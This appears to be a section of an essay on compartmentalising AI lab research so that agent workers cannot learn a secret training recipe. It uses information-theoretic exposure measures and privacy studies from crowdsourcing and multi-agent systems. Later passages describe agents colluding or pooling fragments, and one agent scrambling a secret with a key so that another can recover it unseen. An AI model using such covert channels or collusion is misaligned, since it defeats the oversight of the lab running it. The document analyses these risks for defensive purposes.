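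A planner can get the same saving without sharing by giving each agent ten different changes to test. That works for the first round, but if two changes help, an agent has to test whether they also help together, and that agent has to know about both.

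## What a subtask reveals to the worker who does it

If a laboratory wants agents to do its research without any of them learning the recipe, it has to rely on an argument with four premises:

1. Research splits into subtasks.
2. A worker can do each subtask with little context.
3. A worker with little context learns little about the recipe.
4. Workers who each learn little would still know little if they combined what they had seen.

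The experiments with people, language models and agents mostly tested how tasks can be split and how much context workers need. Some research subtasks, such as monitoring a training run, need little context, but debugging and choosing the next experiment need a lot. The experiments are weak evidence about what workers learn, because the experimenters had no reason to hide anything from them. Meyerson and colleagues, for example, put the full solving procedure in every worker's prompt. The planner still has the whole recipe even if all four premises are true.

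### Measuring exposure in bits

One way to measure a worker's exposure is by how much everything the worker saw would help an outsider guess the recipe. Material that rules out half of a set of equally likely recipes gives one bit of information, and ruling out half of the remainder gives another.

This quantity is the mutual information between the recipe and what the worker sees. If R is the recipe and V is everything the worker sees, then

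I(R; V) = H(R) − H(R | V)

H(R) is the outsider's uncertainty about the recipe before reading V, in bits, and H(R | V) is the average uncertainty that remains afterward.

The measured exposure depends on what the outsider already knows. Telling a worker about a technique that every laboratory uses adds no exposure, because the outsider would have assumed it anyway. The measure also treats all bits alike, although a single choice that took months to find may be worth more than the rest of the recipe. Nobody could calculate it exactly for a real project, since that would require listing every possible recipe and its probability, but it helps compare ways to split the same work.

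### An invented recipe with eight choices

Suppose a new training method comes down to eight yes-or-no choices, such as whether to filter the data. An outsider knows the eight questions, thinks both answers to each are equally likely, and can't infer one answer from another. There are then 256 possible recipes, and learning each choice gives the outsider one bit of information.

| Who | What they see | Exposure | Recipes still possible |
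|---|---|---:|---:|
| A worker who runs both options for one choice, without seeing the results | One question, but not the answer | 0 bits | 256 |
| A worker who codes one choice | One answer | 1 bit | 128 |
| A worker who debugs a failing run | Six answers | 6 bits | 4 |
| The debugger and a coder who saw one of the other two choices | Seven answers | 7 bits | 2 |
| Eight coders who each saw a different choice | Eight answers | 8 bits | 1 |

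The worker who runs both options might train one model with the data filter and one without, and save the results where only the planner can read them. If the worker can read the results, it can probably guess which option the laboratory will adopt. If the laboratory adopts the option that did better 90 per cent of the time, seeing the results is worth about half a bit:

1 + 0.9 log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.53

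Hiding one choice this way takes two training runs, one for each option. The number doubles with each added choice, so hiding six would take 64, one for each combination.

For the exposure to be zero bits, the outsider must also already know the eight questions. In practice, the list of questions may be the most valuable part of the recipe. A worker asked to test an unusual training objective learns that the laboratory takes it seriously, even if they never learn the result.

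### Work that has to fit the recipe

A theorem called the data-processing inequality sets a minimum for exposure. It states that nobody can add information about a source by processing what they have received from it. If a worker knows about the recipe only through V, and W is the work it returns, then

I(R; W) ≤ I(R; V)

Suppose the planner needs code that fits three two-way choices in the recipe, and each combination of choices needs different code. The finished code then contains three bits of information about the recipe, so the worker must have received at least three bits, however the briefing is worded. A worker told nothing about the choices could only guess, and its code would fit one time in eight.

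The planner can get around the limit by asking for work that doesn't depend on its choices. A worker could write code that supports both answers to all three questions, and the planner could then pick the answers in a settings file that the worker never sees. This requires extra code and testing eight combinations instead of one. Similarly, a data loader that works with any recipe can be very useful without requiring the planner to reveal anything about the recipe.

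Debugging is harder to arrange this way. The fault in the example might come from a clash between two of the six choices the worker saw. Those two choices would then have been enough, but nobody would have known which two to show until the worker had found the fault.

The inequality also assumes that the recipe existed before the worker started. A worker assigned to find out which of several objectives works best will, if it succeeds, know that part of the recipe even if the planner told it nothing.

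### Small tasks and large secrets

Researchers have studied a similar problem in crowd work, where an employer splits a job into small online tasks for strangers. *Instance-Privacy Preserving Crowdsourcing* (Kajino, Baba and Kashima, 2014) measured exposure as mutual information and compared it with the loss in work quality.

One experiment used 500 photographs of people doing one of ten activities, such as fishing or playing the guitar. Workers had to mark where the heads were without learning what the activity was. The researchers cut the photographs, which were at most 500 pixels across, into overlapping squares from 50 to 300 pixels wide. Above 100 pixels, larger squares hardly improved the marking. But when other workers tried to guess the activity from squares containing a head, their guesses kept getting more accurate as the squares got larger. An employer who used squares of about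 100 pixels would therefore get nearly the full quality while revealing less about the activity.

Kajino and colleagues explain that this works when a worker can do the task from a small part of the data but would need to see more to learn the secret. For example, a worker can recognise a head from a small part of a picture but usually needs more of it to tell that someone is fishing. They expected the same to hold for transcribing a recorded meeting, since a worker can write down a few words without learning what the meeting was about.

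A small extract of a research recipe can often reveal its secret, because an unusual objective may fit on one line of code. Debugging, however, may require seeing most of the project. Spreading a secret thinly hides it from workers who need it as well as from those who don't. Ought's judges had this problem when the evidence they needed was spread throughout a film review.

Their measure also counts a wrong guess as exposure if the picture led workers to it, because false rumours can harm a person. A laboratory would worry less about wrong guesses, because a rival that copies the wrong recipe mostly wastes its own money.

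### What people and models recognise in a fragment

In *CrowdMask*, Kaur, Gordon and colleagues (2017) tested how small a fragment has to be before people can't tell what it shows. Ten people saw each fragment and chose from five possible answers. When the fragment was a tenth of the whole, seven of the ten recognised a credit card and four recognised a face.

Identifying a particular person was much harder. About 60 per cent of people who saw a whole face could pick out another photograph of the same person from a line-up of six. This fell to 13 per cent for people who saw one of three pieces of the face, and to 7.9 per cent for those who saw one of 16. Random guessing would succeed 17 per cent of the time, so the pieces seem to have hidden the person's identity completely, although the groups were small.

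Workers could also work out what was next to a fragment. Someone who sees a pair of shoulders can tell that a face is probably just above. On ten images chosen for this test, workers predicted which neighbouring pieces contained private information. About 95 per cent of the pieces they flagged did contain some, and they found about 93 per cent of all such pieces.

An agent that sees part of a training program is in a similar position. It may recognise the general method at once, but not the exact settings, and then infer what the hidden parts probably do. A capable model has read much of the published research, so it will recognise far more than a typical crowd worker would.

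*Ask Without Telling* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how well a model can infer a user's task from requests for help with it. A small model on the user's own computer asked a stronger model in the cloud, DeepSeek-V4 Pro, for help with 100 tasks, including budgeting, logic puzzles and programming. The cloud model then read the whole exchange and guessed the setting of each task and the kind of computation the user wanted.

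Removing names and numbers barely helped. The cloud model's first guess was still right about the setting 93 to 96 per cent of the time and about the computation 95 to 99 per cent of the time. In one of the paper's examples, a health authority asks how to share scarce medical supplies among hospitals. Even if the request contains no names or quantities, anyone who reads it can guess that there is an emergency. Similarly, a laboratory that deletes the settings from a briefing still reveals almost everything else.

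### Decoys and disguises

A planner can try to hide the purpose of a request by mixing it with decoys (plausible but fake requests) or by wording it more generically. Wang and colleagues tested both, along with a more thorough method of their own. The ranges in the table cover three local models. Token counts are averages per task, in millions.

| How the local model protected the request | Setting guessed | Computation guessed | Tokens | Rounds of questions |
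|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No protection | 94–98% | 95–99% | 0.5–0.7 | 1 |
| 5 decoys | 9–10% | 26–30% | 2.5–2.9 | 8–9 |
| 20 decoys | 3–8% | 18–30% | 11.4–12.7 | 36–40 |
| Generic mathematical wording | 1–3% | 48–49% | 2.3–2.5 | 7–8 |
| Full disguise | 0% | 0% | 2.3–2.5 | 7 |

Twenty decoys used roughly 20 times as many tokens as an unprotected request, and the cloud model still often guessed the computation. Given five guesses, it named the right computation for 46 to 68 per cent of the tasks. Picking one request at random from the 21 would have been right only about 5 per cent of the time if each had involved a different computation.

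Decoys would take even more resources in research that involves experiments, because the planner would have to disguise a training run with additional training runs rather than additional questions.

Generic wording replaced hospitals with "demand groups" and medical supplies with "resource types". This hid the setting well, but about half the time the cloud model could still infer what kind of computation the user wanted. The researchers had not tried to hide the computation at this stage.

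The full disguise turns the task into a different problem with the same solution. For the hospitals, the local model handles each type of supply separately and draws a map with one column of points for each hospital. A point's height is the number of units handed out so far. For example, a route that goes from 0 to 2 and then to 3 gives two units to the first hospital and one to the second. Each step has a penalty, which is higher if the step leaves an important hospital short, so the route with the lowest total penalty is the best way to share the supplies. The local model then rewrites the map as a question about sending data through a computer network and keeps a private list of what everything stands for.

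All the methods in the table solved every task, so the protection took extra computing time but didn't reduce quality. This is probably due more to the tasks than to the methods. The researchers had kept only tasks that the local models couldn't reliably do alone, but the cloud model solved all of them when it saw the original request. With harder problems, a disguise would be more likely to lose something important.

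Someone also has to understand the original problem well enough to see that it is equivalent to finding a route. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this is difficult for complex tasks, and that the method works less well for questions tied to their subject, such as what a certain medicine does. In a laboratory, the planner would have to create the disguise, and some subtasks can't be disguised. For example, an agent that repairs a training program has to open it, and could then see what it is regardless of how the briefing describes it.

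Other systems give up some quality for privacy. In PAPILLON, a local model rewrites a user's request, sends it to a stronger model and adapts the answer. *Beyond Direct Identifiers* (2026) reports that PAPILLON maintained answer quality on 85.5 per cent of requests and leaked 7.5 per cent of the private information.

*Need to Know* (2026) separates private details that the remote model needs from those it doesn't, and counts only the unnecessary ones as leaks. This makes sense for medical advice, where a person has to mention a symptom but not an employer. In research, a necessary detail, such as an unusual training objective, may itself be the secret, so a briefing could get a perfect score on this measure and still reveal it.

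Splitting a request to protect privacy may not help much either. *P2Skill* (2026) describes a system that divides requests between a local and a cloud model. In the final version of its instructions for splitting a request, the default is to keep the whole input as one subtask.

### Questions that reveal nothing

Computer scientists have long studied a stricter version of this problem, called instance hiding. In *On Hiding Information from an Oracle*, Abadi, Feigenbaum and Kilian (1989) considered someone who wants the value of a function f for a private input x but can't calculate it, and a more powerful helper who can calculate f for any input. This person changes x into another input y, asks the helper for f(y), and uses the answer to work out f(x). The aim is to choose y so that the helper can't work out x.

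For some functions this works perfectly. Suppose the private question is which power of 2 leaves a remainder of 9 when divided by 11. The person asking picks a random number, say 7, and multiplies 9 by 2⁷, which gives a remainder of 8. They then ask the helper which power of 2 leaves a remainder of 8, and the helper answers 3. They subtract the random number to get 3 − 7 = −4. The remainders repeat every ten powers, so −4 is equivalent to 6, and 2⁶ = 64 does leave a remainder of 9. Because the 7 was random, the helper was equally likely to receive any other question of this kind, so the exposure is zero bits.

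Many other functions don't allow this. Abadi and colleagues proved that for NP-hard problems, which include many scheduling and packing problems, nobody with ordinary computing power can get the answer from a single helper while hiding everything about the input except its size. The proof relies on an assumption that most complexity theorists accept. It does not rule out weaker protection, such as the hospital disguise, which hides the problem's subject but reveals its mathematical structure to the cloud model.

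With more than one helper, perfect hiding becomes possible again. *Encrypted Queries to Multiple Oracles* (1990) shows that two helpers are enough for any function with a yes-or-no answer, provided they never communicate. If they can plan beforehand but can't communicate while they work, as many helpers as the input has bits are enough. These theorems apply to precisely defined functions, and nobody knows how to express "find out why this training run keeps failing" as such a function.

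### Harmless pieces that combine

Splitting a secret between workers hides it only if they don't communicate. Suppose a laboratory wants workers to multiply a secret number, 40, by 3 and keep only the last two digits. The planner gives one worker 73, picked at random, and another 67, because 73 + 67 ends in 40. The workers return 19 and 1, and the planner adds these to get 20, the last two digits of 120. Neither worker alone has learned anything about the secret, since the number each received could belong to any secret from 0 to 99, but they could recover it by adding their numbers together and keeping the last two digits.

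Two workers who each have zero exposure can therefore have nearly seven bits of exposure together. So a planner can't tell whether a set of subtasks is safe by checking them one at a time.

A subtask can also reveal private facts when the data is ordinary. *On Sharing Private Data with Multiple Non-Colluding Adversaries* (2013) gives the example of someone who wants crowd workers to process medical prescriptions. A worker who sees every field learns who is taking which medicine, so the employer has to divide the fields among workers. *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a survey of privacy in agent systems, distinguishes inference, where a single response gives away a hidden fact, from composition, where it takes two or more responses.

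Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal (2025), in *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts*, tested composition in 119 invented scenarios. In one, an agent knows customers' names, another knows what each customer bought, and a third knows about insurance claims. Someone who questions all three can learn that John, who has no diagnosed heart condition, has bought a blood-pressure monitor and a cholesterol test, and can infer that he is probably worried about his heart.

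The questioner in the tests was an agent that already had a correct plan for what to ask. The agents with the data tried to block harmful questions and answer harmless ones. In the table, the first number is how often the secret stayed hidden, and the second is how often the questioner got the answer to a harmless question.

| How the agents decided whether to answer | Qwen3-32B | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 |
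|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary step-by-step reasoning | 31% / 69% | 34% / 66% | 71% / 64% |
| Estimating what the questioner knows and wants | 89% / 57% | 97% / 53% | 94% / 62% |
| Sharing records and voting, with one objection enough to block | 87% / 70% | 90% / 70% | 88% / 66% |

With ordinary reasoning, the Qwen agents gave away the secret 69 per cent of the time, as often as they gave a harmless answer. They evidently couldn't tell the two apart. Agents that thought about the questioner's intentions kept far more secrets but refused more harmless requests. In a laboratory, each refusal of a harmless request could leave a worker without something it needs.

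Voting gave the best balance for Qwen and Gemini, but it makes it harder to keep agents apart. The agents shared the questions they had received and the answers they had given so that they could judge whether the next answer would complete a secret. Each agent kept its own data private, but all of them could read the pieces that the questioner had already collected.

### Information that travels between agents

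Planners also tend to send workers more information than they need. In *AgentLeak*, El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah (2026) gave 1,000 tasks in healthcare, finance, law and business to systems in which a planner delegates to workers. They counted a message as a leak if it contained private information that the task did not require. In one medical workflow, the final appointment confirmation leaked nothing, but an agent had sent a patient's complete medical record to a worker that only had to verify something.

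Messages between agents leaked private information in 68.8 per cent of runs, while final outputs leaked it in 27.2 per cent. A single agent's final output leaked it more often, in 43.2 per cent of runs. Splitting the work kept some private information out of the final answer but spread it among the workers. The models were old, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so current planners may write more selective briefings. But the planners in these runs were not told to save tokens or to protect a recipe above all else, and most planners in use today aren't either.

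Workers can also reveal things to each other through their results. Asif and Amiri (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Privacy Control for Sequential Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, studied chains in which each agent has its own secret and passes its output to the next. They derived an upper limit on how much the final output can reveal about all the secrets together. If each of N agents leaks at most ε bits about its own secret, the limit is

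(2ᴺ − 1) × ε

For five agents that each leak at most 0.1 bits, this gives a limit of 3.1 bits. If the secrets and all the agents' other inputs are independent of each other, the data-processing inequality reduces the limit to the sum of the individual limits, 0.5 bits. But neither limit holds if the agents share other inputs, and agents that work on the same code base share a great deal. One agent could scramble its secret with a random key, so that its output reveals nothing by itself, and a later agent with the same key could unscramble it.

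In tests on medical questions with a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, Asif and Amiri's estimate of average leakage roughly doubled, from 0.49 to 1.05, as the chain grew from two agents to five. They then trained the agents to make their outputs depend less on their secrets. In the five-agent chain, this raised the share of secrets that stayed hidden from 21 to 70 per cent and lowered success on harmless tasks from 87 to 81 per cent. The six-point drop is small, but the agents in these tests did not need the secrets to answer the questions, whereas a research worker's output often has to depend on the recipe to be useful.

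Secrets are also more likely to leak in longer chains of agents. If four agents each see a secret and each has a 10 per cent chance of repeating it, the chance that at least one does so is 34 per cent. *PRISM* (2026) found that the share of tasks with a leak rose steadily as chains grew from one agent to four.

### When workers pool what they have seen

Crowd workers are mostly strangers, which makes it harder for them to combine what they know. Kajino and colleagues calculated the risk for a job in which an employer cuts a picture into n pieces and gives them to n workers chosen at random from a pool of N. If J of the people in the pool are secretly cooperating, the probability that they get at least two pieces of the same picture is

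1 − C(N − J, n) / C(N, n) − J × C(N − J, n − 1) / C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. With four pieces and a pool of 1,000, ten cooperating workers would get two or more pieces of about one picture in 1,900. A hundred of them would get two or more pieces of about one in 19.

An employer can also try to detect cooperation. *Sensitive Task Assignments in Crowdsourcing Markets with Colluding Workers* (2018) proposes using workers' answers to estimate how likely each pair is to be sharing information, and choosing workers accordingly. This would be difficult with agents, because copies of the same model often give the same answers without communicating.

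Someone can combine what agents have seen even if the agents don't cooperate. A laboratory usually keeps its agents' logs to find mistakes and check for misbehaviour. If it keeps them all in one place, an intruder who copies them gets every worker's piece, which has the same effect as setting J equal to N. The laboratory could delete the logs or store them separately, but anyone investigating a failure involving several workers would then have to work without them or bring them back together.
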